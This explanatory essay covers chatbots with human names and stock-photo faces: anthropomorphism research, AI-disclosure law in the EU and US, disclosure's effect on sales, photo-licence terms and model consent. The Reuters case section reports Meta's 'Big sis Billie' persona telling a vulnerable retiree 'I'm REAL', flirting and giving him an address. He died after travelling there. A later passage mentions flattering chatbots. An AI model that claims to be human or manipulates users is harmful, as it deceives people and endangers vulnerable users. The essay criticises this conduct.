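Suppose the company adds "AI assistant" under Sophie's name. One customer, who had thought a woman was typing, now learns that Sophie is software. Another already knew that but still feels rude closing the window without saying thank you. A third accepts that the replies are automatic but assumes that the woman in the picture works for the company and monitors the chats.

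The label corrects customers' mistake about who is answering if they see and understand it. It doesn't correct the belief that a human supervisor is reading the chat. That requires a more specific sentence, such as "Our staff do not read this chat".

Labelling a chatbot as a machine doesn't stop users from being polite to it, because their politeness doesn't depend on believing it is human. Díaz and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that anthropomorphism is largely automatic and can occur even after people are told explicitly that they are dealing with a machine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes the same point about stronger feelings, noting that some users of Replika, an app that its makers describe as an "AI friend", consider themselves its friends while knowing that it isn't human. The paper argues that a notice may even deepen trust in a system, the opposite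 of what lawmakers assume. It bases this argument on earlier studies and does not measure what happens when a shop labels its chatbot.

Users who know the facts but still respond to a chatbot as they would to a person aren't being deceived in the ordinary sense, just as people can cry at a film without thinking that the actors have died. But an operator can exploit that response even when a label tells users the facts, for instance by showing a sad-looking Sophie to customers who are trying to cancel a subscription. In an older blog post, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, warned about companies "tapping into unearned human trust". They wrote that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it causes people to act against their own goals.

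### Dishonest anthropomorphism, counterfeit people and mascots

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these effects makes humanlike design wrong, and so about whether a label is enough.

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben, Smart and Grimm, 2017) discusses household robots and privacy. People read a robot's eyes as they would a person's, so they may relax when it looks away even though a camera elsewhere on its body is still recording. In such "dishonest anthropomorphism", a human feature leads people to believe something false about a machine that would be true of a person. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) classifies the forms this can take and the harms each can cause, and stresses that such designs exploit people's ingrained habits of perception.

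This account fits the headset photograph fairly well. A person in a headset can hear a complaint, remember it and answer for what she promised. If the chatbot forgets everything when the window closes, the picture has misled the customer about what will happen next. A small label may not prevent this, because a customer can know that Sophie is software and still expect her to remember. The same photograph misleads customers less if the chatbot keeps the complaint and passes it on.

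In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that software passing for a person harms people besides those it deceives. He compared it to forged money, which makes people doubt genuine notes too. By the same reasoning, every unlabelled Sophie makes customers a little less willing to believe that an employee on another site is real. Dennett wanted AI companies to mark their products reliably and face heavy penalties for failing to. A label that users notice answers most of his objection, because they no longer mistake the chatbot for a person.

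A label doesn't resolve the concern Eric Schwitzgebel raised in *AI Systems Must Not Confuse Users about Their Sentience or Moral Status* (2023). He argued that a system's design should prompt emotional reactions that fit its real moral status, meaning how far its interests matter for their own sake. If a chatbot can't suffer, its appearance shouldn't make people feel guilty about leaving it, and if a future system can suffer, it shouldn't look like an ordinary appliance. A photograph of a living woman prompts users to feel the concern for a chatbot that they would owe a person. The extra sympathy that Li and colleagues' participants felt for the failing "Jamie" was a mild version of this. On a parcel-tracking page, the misplaced concern may lead only to a few polite words, so the proposal matters much more for companions that people talk to every night. Applying it also requires deciding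 what the system's moral status is, and people disagree about that.

Defenders of the photograph compare it to a mascot. They argue that audiences know the conventions behind the cartoon tiger on a cereal packet or the woman in a toothpaste advertisement, so these pictures deceive nobody even though they aren't literally true.

The mascot comparison works for a talking parcel with eyes. It is much weaker for a woman in a headset, because real employees also appear in chat windows and customers have no settled convention for telling the two apart. The chatbot also answers questions, unlike the woman in a toothpaste advertisement. Because the mascot defence depends on what users believe, an operator who relies on it should be willing to ask them whether they think they are talking to the woman pictured, and to change the picture if a fair number say yes.

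### A persona that claimed to be real

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes what happened when a chatbot's messages contradicted its labels. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta itself had created. An earlier version had used the likeness of the television personality Kendall Jenner, and this one had a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman.

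The chatbot flirted with him and proposed that they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train there, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

Meta disclosed at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under her name in small type. Her picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

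Wongbandue's daughter told Reuters that he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real. The transcript supports this, since he asked directly whether it was real and acted on the answer. His illness made him easier to mislead than most users, but a company that offers a chatbot to the general public can expect to reach people like him. Reuters saw Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, which were more than 200 pages long and didn't restrict bots from telling users they were real people. Meta declined to explain why it allowed this. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still suggesting dates.

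A shop's Sophie is very different from Billie. Billie's picture was not a photograph, and people were persuaded mostly by the messages. In both cases, though, everything else on the screen, including what the chatbot writes, can outweigh a small tag. Somebody setting up an assistant should ask it "Are you a real person?" in several wordings before customers do, and treat any answer but a plain no as a fault.

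### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people are clearly told they are dealing with AI, no later than the start of the conversation. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

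The law makes an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would limit this to cases that leave such a person with almost no doubt, and adds that people may know chatbots exist and still not recognise one. It mentions a profile picture of a human among the features that can affect whether the AI is obvious, so a stock photograph weakens the operator's best argument for leaving out a notice. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that a recognisably non-human animation can make the AI obvious. A public website can't rely much on that either, because the Commission would refuse the exception where the likely users include children, elderly people or others who may find the AI less obvious.

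The guidelines are also fairly specific about the notice. A banner such as "You are interacting with an AI system" or an opening message to the same effect will usually be enough, and the Commission suggests adding a permanent badge where the risks justify it. None of these is enough alone:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a general notice that services on the website use AI
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
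- a technical description, such as a statement that the system uses large language models

The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, insurance and complaints handling. Crolic's angry customers would have been in one of these settings. A chatbot must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks, which Billie did not do.

When a florist subscribes to a supplier's chat software and uploads a photograph for the chatbot, the duty to inform users may still rest on the supplier. The florist may be only a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its authority. A careful florist will check that the supplier's notice still appears and that the new picture and name don't distract users from it. EU consumer law also forbids misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service, whether or not it is obvious that they are dealing with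 an AI.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A recent amendment gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but it didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Commission interprets as including realistic AI-generated personas that don't resemble any particular person. The rule does not cover ordinary photographs. A company that replaces its stock photograph with a generated face may therefore have to label the picture as well as the chatbot, even though the photograph could mislead customers just as easily about who was answering.

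### Rules in the United States

No single American rule corresponds to Article 50, and the state laws differ in what triggers them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator isn't liable if it discloses the bot in a way that is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform. Prosecutors would find intent hard to prove against a shop that describes its products honestly but doesn't say that Sophie is a bot. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

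Maine's rule matches the deception argument more closely because it doesn't mention intent. The Maine Legislature (2025) forbade businesses to use a chatbot in a way that may mislead "a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice that it isn't. Under a rule like this, the photograph makes the notice necessary by making the mistake more likely, but it can also distract customers from the notice.

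Utah requires less, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a comparison by the law firm Wiley. In ordinary sales, a business has to disclose the AI only when a consumer clearly asks. It can avoid a penalty for failing to answer if the AI has clearly identified itself as AI at the start and throughout. Higher-risk financial, legal and health services must give a prominent notice whether or not anyone asks.

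A newer group of laws covers companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states with such laws require clear disclosure, and all except Hawaii exempt chatbots used for business purposes. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, goes furthest by requiring companies to prevent these chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. From 1 January 2027, New York will ban chatbots that pretend to be human when talking to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). These laws respond to cases like Billie's and mostly don't apply to Sophie.

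The FTC relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. An old blog post by its staff said people should know "if they're communicating with a real person or a machine", but a staff post isn't a rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* quotes the newer leadership's view that the agency should enforce existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". In April 2026 the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that the agency encourages growth in the AI market by pursuing companies that deceive, according to DLA Piper (2026). The cases these two law firms describe concern false claims about what a product does, such as how accurate it is, not a chatbot's portrait. Crowdfund Insider's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Chatbots and Student Loan Scams* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the agency also ordered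 seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to hand over information about chatbots that imitate human relationships.

None of these rules mentions the common arrangement of a human photograph with the letters "AI" in small type beside it. Their wording suggests the following answers, which a court could reject:

| Rule | When it applies to a shop's chatbot | Whether a small "AI" tag is enough |
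|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Always, unless the AI is obvious | Probably not, if users can easily miss it |
| California | The operator intends to mislead buyers | Only if it is clear and conspicuous |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer might think a person is answering | Only if it is clear and conspicuous |
| Utah, ordinary sales | A customer clearly asks | Not in place of an answer, unless it is clear from start to finish |
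| FTC | The persona misleads customers about something that matters to them | No set format; it depends on what customers understand |

An operator who wants one design for all of these places can open every chat with a sentence such as "I'm an automated assistant, not a person", keep a readable label beside the name, and have the chatbot answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. These measures cost almost nothing to add, and the remaining worry is their effect on business.

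### What disclosure does to trust and sales

Companies have some reason to fear that they will lose sales if they tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, had either chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites the study as the first large-scale experiment on selling with AI. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient human sellers, but when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79%. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script.

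The figure doesn't transfer directly to a chat window. The company made these phone calls, and people interrupted by a call may feel entitled to hang up on a machine. A customer who opens a chat wants something and so has a reason to stay. People in 2019 also had far less practice talking to capable software.

This result is awkward to cite against disclosure, because if most of the sales disappeared once customers knew the truth, most had depended on customers not knowing, which is the gain described in the deception argument. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but that is no longer an option in the EU, where the notice has to come by the start of the conversation.

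Studies of AI-made content also find that people respond less favourably when told AI was used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-made. These findings may not apply to a conversation with Sophie about a refund, because readers may care about an author's effort in a way that customers don't care about a chatbot's.

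The same review reports that people penalize AI-written text when they believe that some of the material comes from AI and some doesn't. If this holds for customer service, a site that uses similar portraits for employees and software could make customers suspicious of its real staff as well as the software. Using photographs only for employees would let customers tell the two apart.

Some newer chatbot experiments find that a plain label has much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A basic notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect compared with no notice. The most likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to AI, as nearly everyone did in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

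Disclosing that Sophie is software should lose a company more sales the more of its customers had taken her for a person. If nearly all of them already know, the company can add a prominent label at little risk. A company that expects to lose many sales must think that many of its customers don't know, and those are the customers to whom it most owes the information.

A plain label also protects people less than its supporters might hope. In the study of flattering chatbots, warning people that the chatbot tended to flatter slightly reduced their trust in its moral character (by 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11). The warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, found that telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. For a shop, the equivalent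 might be "This assistant recommends our own products", which, unlike the label "AI", gives customers a reason to compare prices.

Longer messages are harder to take in. About 98% of the participants who saw the plain AI label in that experiment remembered it afterwards, against 79% of those who saw the longer notice about persuasion. People's memory of what was on the screen is also unreliable, as 29.5% of those who saw no label reported seeing one. If an operator asks customers whether they noticed the "AI" tag under Sophie's photograph, some who never looked at it will say yes.

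## What a stock photo licence allows when the picture becomes an assistant's face

A company's right to use a stock photograph as Sophie's face comes from a licence, which is a contract with the photo library. Telling customers that Sophie is software does not give the company that right. The large libraries' terms mention websites, billboards, mugs and greeting cards but not chatbots' faces, so the company has to work out which general clauses apply.

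Two customers of Adobe Stock, Adobe's photo library, asked on its user forum about using a stock photo as a chatbot's face, and neither got a clear answer. In *Using a free Stock Image with Standard License for a Bot* (2021), one asked whether the standard licence allowed a free picture to be a chatbot's avatar. A forum expert who doesn't work for Adobe advised reading the terms or consulting a specialist lawyer. In *Stock photo usage for chat bots* (2025), the other wanted photographs of models for several fictional agents because generated faces didn't look realistic enough. The same expert replied two months later that one of the pictures the customer had chosen was AI-generated, but did not answer the question about models.

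### The chain of permission

A portrait needs two permissions, because one person took it and another appears in it. They reach the customer in four steps:

1. The photographer usually owns the copyright and can let others copy and publish the picture. Copyright gives the photographer no authority to agree to anything on behalf of the woman in it.
2. The woman signs a model release, the document in which she agrees to stated uses of the picture. Adobe's standard form lets the photographer license it for any use "except pornographic or illegal".
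3. The photographer uploads the picture to a library, which may then license it to customers. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, explains that contributors earn a percentage of each licence fee. In its contributor agreement, Adobe (2024) makes them guarantee that they have a valid release for every identifiable person, and requires copies.
4. The library licenses the picture to a customer on its own terms, which are usually narrower than the release.

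A customer can't rely on the breadth of the release, because the customer's contract is with the library. The woman may have agreed to almost any lawful use, but if the library forbids logos, the customer can't put her in a logo. (Whether signing such a form is adequate consent to becoming a chatbot's face is a separate question.)

A stock library also can't pass on permission that the person in the photograph never gave. In Advertising Week's *When Is It Okay to Use Famous Faces in Your Marketing Materials?*, Shutterstock's head of rights clearance explains that the library can license the copyright in a celebrity photograph but can't grant any rights in the celebrity, because it has no release from them.

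Libraries mark many such pictures "editorial", meaning they are for news and discussion of matters of public interest. Getty Images' *Can I use this image or video for my projects?* gives the example of a picture of a runner in a branded shirt. A blog about the benefits of exercise may use it editorially, but its use on a website selling sports goods would be commercial. A company's chatbot is also a commercial use, so a news photograph of a real call-centre worker is unsuitable. Getty Images offers a service that tries to obtain missing permissions, but most companies would find it easier to choose another picture.

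### What a Getty Images licence includes

Under the Getty Images licence agreement of April 2026, a customer who pays once for a royalty-free licence may use the picture worldwide, in any medium, any number of times and with no end date (Getty Images, 2026). Getty Images also sells licences priced by use, size, period and territory. These cover only the uses selected, so a company that buys one should make sure the order specifies use in a chatbot.

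Like most stock licences, the royalty-free licence is non-exclusive. Wolff says the industry's business model is based on licensing the same picture repeatedly. A customer who wants exclusive use can ask Getty Images about a buy-out or hire a photographer.

Designers can try a picture in a mock-up for up to 30 days without paying, but they can't publish it. For example, they may show managers three possible faces, but they need a licence before testing those faces on customers.

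Two of Getty Images' rules matter when another company supplies the chat software. Customers may give the original file to subcontractors only if the subcontractors agree to follow the licence. The right to use a picture on an outside platform or AI tool ends immediately if the operator uses the picture for its own purposes or announces plans to. If a supplier changes its terms to allow training on customers' uploads, the customer could therefore lose the right to show the picture there.

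Getty Images can stop licensing a picture at any time. If somebody may have a legal claim over it, Getty Images can also tell existing licensees to stop using it immediately and at their own expense, and it then provides a free replacement. This is a small nuisance for a brochure, but an assistant's replacement picture will probably show a different woman, and people who use the assistant regularly may wonder what happened to the first one.

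### Which libraries vouch for the person's permission

A stock photo library can promise that its picture won't violate the privacy of the person shown or her right of publicity, a legal right in some places to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice. Getty Images makes this promise for royalty-free pictures that aren't marked editorial. The promise covers pictures only "in the form delivered", without the customer's changes or overlays. If the photographer never obtained a release from the woman, she can still object, and the promise affects who pays.

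Getty Images agrees to cover a customer's costs if it breaks this promise, but not costs that result from the customer's changes to the picture or the context in which the customer uses it. A model who complains about becoming a chatbot's face may be complaining about that context, so Getty might not cover the resulting costs.

Under its January 2026 terms, Adobe (2026) will defend customers against claims over privacy and publicity rights, but pays no more than $10,000 per picture. It too excludes claims that arise from context or changes, and also excludes those that arise from combining the picture with other material. An avatar always appears with a name and the chatbot's words, so Adobe could refuse to cover many of the claims a chatbot might provoke. Free pictures usually have no such protection, which is a good reason for a customer like the one who wrote to the forum in 2021 to pay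 for a picture.

The Shutterstock *Terms of Service* in use in April 2024 contain a similar promise for unaltered pictures. Shutterstock says it has releases only where its website states this, so a buyer should check each picture's page. It limits its liability to $10,000 under a standard image licence and $250,000 under an enhanced one, and gives customers five business days to report a claim.

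Getty Images called off its planned merger with Shutterstock after a regulatory obstacle in the United Kingdom, as Ray reported in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (2026). Customers therefore still have to check each company's terms separately.

The free library Unsplash leaves more of the risk with the user. Its contributors confirm that they have releases, but Unsplash says in *Releases and trademarks* that it can't monitor every upload or guarantee which uses are permitted. It recommends asking the contributor whether a release exists. Santos writes in the Unsplash help article *What if there’s a brand or identifiable person depicted in an image* that users are solely responsible for getting any permission they need from the people pictured.

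The basic rules of Pexels, another free library, list what users must not do but include no promise about releases. A company can still use either library, but it should obtain the release itself or choose a picture without a recognisable person.

### Emma beside the chat window

Emma is an invented example. She is the assistant of a company that supplies gas and electricity, and her face is a royalty-free photograph of a smiling woman in a headset. The three large commercial libraries treat the company's possible uses of the picture differently:

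| Use | Getty Images (April 2026) | Adobe (January 2026) | Shutterstock (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a logo or trademark | Only with written consent and an extra fee | No registration as a trademark | Forbidden |
| In templates for resale | Only with written consent and an extra fee | Extended licence needed | Enhanced licence needed |
| With a sensitive subject | Allowed with a notice | Forbidden | Forbidden if the portrayal is offensive |
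| With AI | Forbidden, apart from internal indexing and permitted editing | Forbidden for creating, training, testing or improving AI | No specific clause |

The simplest use is a still picture beside the chat window on the company's own website. All three libraries allow customers to put pictures on websites. According to Adobe's plain-language summary, its limit of 500,000 copies or viewers doesn't apply to web views, so heavy traffic isn't a problem either.

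Getty Images bars customers from using a picture "for any machine learning and/or artificial intelligence purposes" without explicit authorisation. It isn't obvious whether showing a picture as an AI's face is such a purpose.

A broad reading of "any" would forbid using the photo as Emma's face. Getty Images permits AI technology "solely" for internal archiving and searching and for permitted editing, and giving an AI product a face is neither of these. Getty Images also gives no assurance that models have consented to AI uses.

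On a narrower reading, the clause concerns software that takes in the picture as data. The rest of its wording supports this reading, because Getty Images also applies the clause to captions and keywords, defines "training" in detail, and forbids use in technologies that identify people. Emma's software never processes her photograph. The customer's browser displays it like any other picture on the page, and the chatbot would give the same answers without it.

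The narrower reading is more convincing, so the still picture is probably allowed. But Getty Images wrote the clause and could take the other view. Disputes under its agreement normally go to confidential arbitration, so other customers may never hear about a ruling on a chatbot's avatar, even if there has been one. The company can ask Getty Images before launch, and should get any authorisation written into the invoice, order confirmation or licence agreement, because those are the documents Getty Images recognises.

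Adobe's clause causes less trouble because it covers only creating, training, testing or improving AI. Using Emma's photograph as the chatbot's face does none of these, although uploading it to check whether the chatbot can describe pictures would count as testing. Adobe's list of commercial purposes (advertising, marketing, promotion and decoration) raises a smaller doubt, because an assistant that only takes meter readings doesn't obviously promote anything. Its portrait could still count as decoration.

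Unsplash's wording is the least favourable. In the August 2026 version of the help article *What do you mean by “compiling images to replicate a similar or competing service”?*, Santos writes that use "in connection with" AI purposes is restricted. A chatbot's portrait has some connection with AI even if no AI processes it. Pexels's restriction is aimed at collecting pictures to train or evaluate AI models, so it has little bearing on a single avatar.

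To keep within the licence, the company also needs to tell customers that Emma is software. Shutterstock forbids using a picture in a "deceptive context", which could include an unlabelled Emma whom customers take for an employee. Getty Images and Adobe forbid unlawful uses, so the company may also breach its photo licence if it omits a notice that the EU's AI Act requires. Pexels forbids implying that the person pictured endorses a product, so a message such as "I'd recommend our boiler cover" beside a Pexels photograph would be risky even with a clear AI label.

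### Emma as the emblem of the brand

After a successful first year, the marketing department wants Emma's face on the app icon, the vans and the top of every bill. Getty Images forbids using a picture as the distinguishing feature of a trademark, business name or logo unless the customer gets written consent and pays an extra fee. Shutterstock extends its ban to any "indication of origin", which seems to cover a face on a van. Pexels also forbids using its pictures in trademarks and business names.

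Adobe's wording is less strict. It forbids registering a trademark that contains the picture, and claiming ownership to stop others from using it, but its terms for photographs don't expressly forbid an unregistered logo. A company could argue that it may therefore put Emma on its vans. But it would be building its brand around a picture that it couldn't stop competitors from licensing too.

It is harder to say when an avatar becomes a logo. A small portrait in the chat window illustrates the assistant, but the same portrait alone on an app icon identifies the company. The case is less clear if the company shows Emma in all its chats for five years and customers come to recognise her more readily than its name. None of these libraries sets a number of appearances or years after which a picture counts as a logo. The safest arrangement is to keep the company's own logo in the chat window and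 never use Emma's face alone to identify the business. The photo licence doesn't prevent the company from registering the word "Emma" as a trademark, because that doesn't use the photograph.

### Emma animated by an AI tool

The company can also upload the still photograph to an AI tool that turns it into a video in which the woman appears to blink, nod and speak. Getty Images lets customers edit pictures, and its AI clause has an exception for permitted editing with AI, so one short animated greeting may be allowed.

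Getty Images forbids indirect training, and gives uploading a picture to an outside AI tool "that acquires rights" as an example. The company must therefore read the tool's conditions before uploading Emma's picture, and choose another tool if the maker may use uploads to improve the product.

An assistant that speaks every new answer is further from ordinary editing than a recorded greeting, which somebody can watch before customers do. A live avatar keeps producing new footage of the woman for as long as the service runs, with words that nobody has checked. Getty Images' ban on training applies if the tool creates or fine-tunes a model of her face. If the tool only applies an existing model to the picture each time, it is unclear from the wording whether the ban applies.

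Adobe lets customers modify pictures and would forbid the animation only if it involved creating, training, testing or improving an AI system. But it won't defend customers against claims that arise from a modification, even one made with Adobe's own products. Getty Images' and Shutterstock's promises about the woman's rights cover only the original picture, not a talking version. So the company may be allowed to animate Emma but still have to pay any claim itself.

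Adobe is stricter with people who sell pictures through its library. Under its guidance on generative AI, contributors may use a person's image as a prompt only if they have a signed release from that person and upload it with the result. A customer who animates Emma usually hasn't seen her release. A company that wants a talking assistant should first get specific written permission from the library, or hire a performer who agrees to this use.

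### Emma sold to other companies

Suppose the utility sells its assistant to six smaller suppliers, with Emma's name, replies and photograph. Getty Images doesn't let customers transfer or sublicense a picture. A customer can buy a licence on behalf of a client, but the licence then belongs to only one of them, so one purchase can't cover all seven companies.

Getty Images requires customers to get extra permission before putting a picture in an "electronic or digital template" intended for resale or distribution, such as a website template. An assistant that buyers install and adapt to their own tariffs looks much like such a template.

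The case is less clear if the utility runs the assistant on its own servers and the other companies only display the chat window. They never receive a template file, but each uses Emma's face to serve its own customers, which probably still goes beyond a licence held by the utility alone.

Adobe's extended licence lets a designer sell templates containing the picture, provided that buyers can use it only as part of the template. Adobe requires a separate licence for each client when the work is designed for a particular client, and pictures from its unlimited-download plans for business teams can't be used in client projects. Shutterstock's enhanced licence covers digital templates, and the company can ask who the clients are. The clearest solution is for each buyer to license the photograph in its own name or choose another face.

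### Emma in debt and sexual-health services

The utility now adds Emma to its page for customers who can't pay their bills. A sexual-health clinic licenses the same photograph for its own assistant, which it can do because the utility's licence is non-exclusive. Patients may recognise the face from the utility's chatbot, which asked for their meter reading last week.

Libraries deal with such uses in a sensitive-use clause. Getty Images' version covers any subject that a reasonable person would find "unflattering or unduly controversial", such as sexually transmitted diseases. The clinic must therefore state that the picture is only illustrative and that the woman is a model. Getty Images suggests the words "Stock photo. Posed by model." The notice protects the woman from being taken for a patient and makes clear to users that she isn't the one answering them. It should appear with the portrait,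 since it would do little good at the foot of another page.

It is less certain whether debt counts as an unflattering subject. Many people are ashamed of owing money, but Emma appears as an adviser and not as somebody in debt, so the company could argue that her role isn't unflattering. However, Getty Images' rule depends on the subject, not the model's role, and the chat may include warnings about debt collection or disconnection. The company should add a short notice, since doing so takes little effort.

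Adobe forbids using a picture with any subject that a reasonable person "could" consider unflattering or controversial, taking the nature of the picture into account, and it doesn't offer the option of a notice. "Could" is a lower threshold than Getty Images' "would", because it is enough that one reasonable person might object. Adobe's examples include tobacco advertisements and suggestions of mental or physical impairment, but not debt or sexual health. A clinic might argue that ordinary medical advice isn't controversial, but it should get Adobe's written agreement first or use a picture without a person.

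Shutterstock's rule depends more on how the picture portrays the model. It forbids showing her as suffering from an illness or taking medicine for one, so an Emma who says "I had the same symptoms" is more likely to break this rule than one who answers questions about test results. Pexels has a similar rule about medical ailments. A language model can make up a personal history unprompted, so the clinic should instruct its assistant not to claim one and test whether the instruction works.

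Pexels and Shutterstock also forbid using pictures of people in connection with any political policy or viewpoint. If a customer asks Emma about a proposed cap on energy prices, the assistant may defend the company's position beside the woman's picture. The company can avoid this by having the assistant link to a statement instead.

### Records to keep

Libraries change their terms and can check how customers use their pictures. Adobe's 2026 terms, for example, forbid misleading uses of editorial pictures, while Adobe (2023) had no such ban. Under Shutterstock's *License history*, the version of the terms that applies depends on when the customer bought the licence or last renewed a subscription. Getty Images can audit customers' records, and charges them for the audit if they have underpaid by 5% or more. Shutterstock's legal team investigates misuse and may resolve it by having the customer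 buy the correct licence.

A company that uses a stock photograph for its assistant should therefore keep:

- the full licence terms as they stood on the day of purchase, and again at each renewal of a subscription
- the invoice or order confirmation, showing who holds the licence, its type and any special authorisation
- the picture's identification number and a copy of its page, including any "editorial" label, release information or extra restrictions
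- the original file with its embedded information, which Getty Images requires customers to preserve
- a list of changes to the picture, the AI tools used and each tool's conditions on uploaded files
- questions sent to the library or photographer, with their replies and, for a picture from a free library, a copy of the release
- dated screenshots of the chat window that show the AI label and any notice about the model
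- a list of every website, app and document where the picture appears, with the date it first appeared there

The list of places lets the company remove Emma quickly if the library withdraws the picture. The dates matter most for pictures from an Adobe plan with unlimited downloads. After such a plan ends, a customer has 30 days to start new uses of pictures it has already downloaded. After that, it can continue existing uses but can't start new ones, so the company could keep Emma on its website but couldn't add her to a new app.

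## What the person in the photograph agreed to

The woman in Emma's picture may not know that she is the face of the energy company's assistant, even if the company follows its photo licence fully and keeps complete records. She signed her model release for the photographer, perhaps years before anyone thought of Emma. The release may make this use of her picture legal, but the company may still be treating her unfairly.

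### Whether a broad release is enough

Critics of the practice can accept that the release is valid. Their argument is that people consent only to what they understood, or could reasonably have understood, when they signed. A stock model expects to appear in advertisements, and an assistant uses her face differently in several ways:

- Somebody writes an advertisement and approves it before anyone sees it. Emma composes new sentences all day, and nobody checks most of them first.
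- The model in an advertisement usually has no name. The assistant gives her face another woman's name, and customers use it.
- Most campaigns end after a few months. An assistant may keep one face for ten years.
- People look at a poster and walk on, but they argue with an assistant, and some send it sexual insults. A woman may mind that strangers direct these at her picture, even if she never reads them.

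The reply is that stock models knowingly sell broad permission. A woman who signs for almost any use knows that she won't choose the customers and may end up advertising funeral insurance. If the release allowed only a few uses, the picture would be harder to license and the photographer might hire somebody else. Adults are entitled to make such a bargain. Models in ordinary advertisements also lend their faces to words they haven't approved.

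The reply is right that the release covers a still picture. Getty Images' standard release allows use in any medium and for any purpose except pornographic or defamatory ones, and lets customers alter the picture and combine it with text. That clearly includes a portrait beside a chat window.

Whether a model could have foreseen her photograph being used for a chatbot depends on when she signed. Chatbots with human portraits existed well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but few people outside the field expected software that would write its own answer to almost any question. A signature from 2012 is therefore weak evidence that a model accepted this use. Someone who signs today has probably heard of AI avatars, though she may be thinking of avatars in advertisements rather than on a gas supplier's helpdesk.

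Stock models commonly get one payment for the session, however often the library licenses the picture. That can be fair if both sides can roughly estimate how the picture will be used. A still portrait in a chat window replaces very little paid work. The single payment is harder to defend when a company turns the picture into a talking presenter, because the company might otherwise have paid the model, or another performer, to record the part.

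Of the usual terms in a standard release, irrevocability suits an assistant worst. Advertisers have a good reason to want it, since they may have printed thousands of posters before a model changes her mind. But a company can replace an assistant's avatar in minutes, so this use of a photograph is one of the easiest to stop, though it may also last the longest.

These tests support the reply to the critics when Emma is labelled, motionless and answering questions about meter readings. They support the critics when the company makes Emma speak, puts her on a page about debt or sexual health, or relies on a release that the woman in the photograph signed before such assistants existed. In those cases the company should ask for the woman's permission or choose a different picture.

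### How Anila Bisha became a minister

Unlike a stock model, the Albanian actor Anila Bisha knew which assistant would have her face. She has worked on stage and screen for almost 40 years. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that in December 2024 she signed a contract that let the state use her image and voice for one year for a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. She recorded extensive video and audio for it, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… prima facie*.

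The assistant's name was Diella, from the Albanian word for "sun". It started in January 2025 as a text chatbot that directed people to the right service. A later version could speak and appeared as an animated figure with Bisha's face, wearing a traditional Albanian costume.

On 11 September 2025 Bisha was at home with her family, watching Prime Minister Edi Rama present his new cabinet, which included Diella. Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". A week later the avatar addressed parliament by video, and opposition lawmakers protested.

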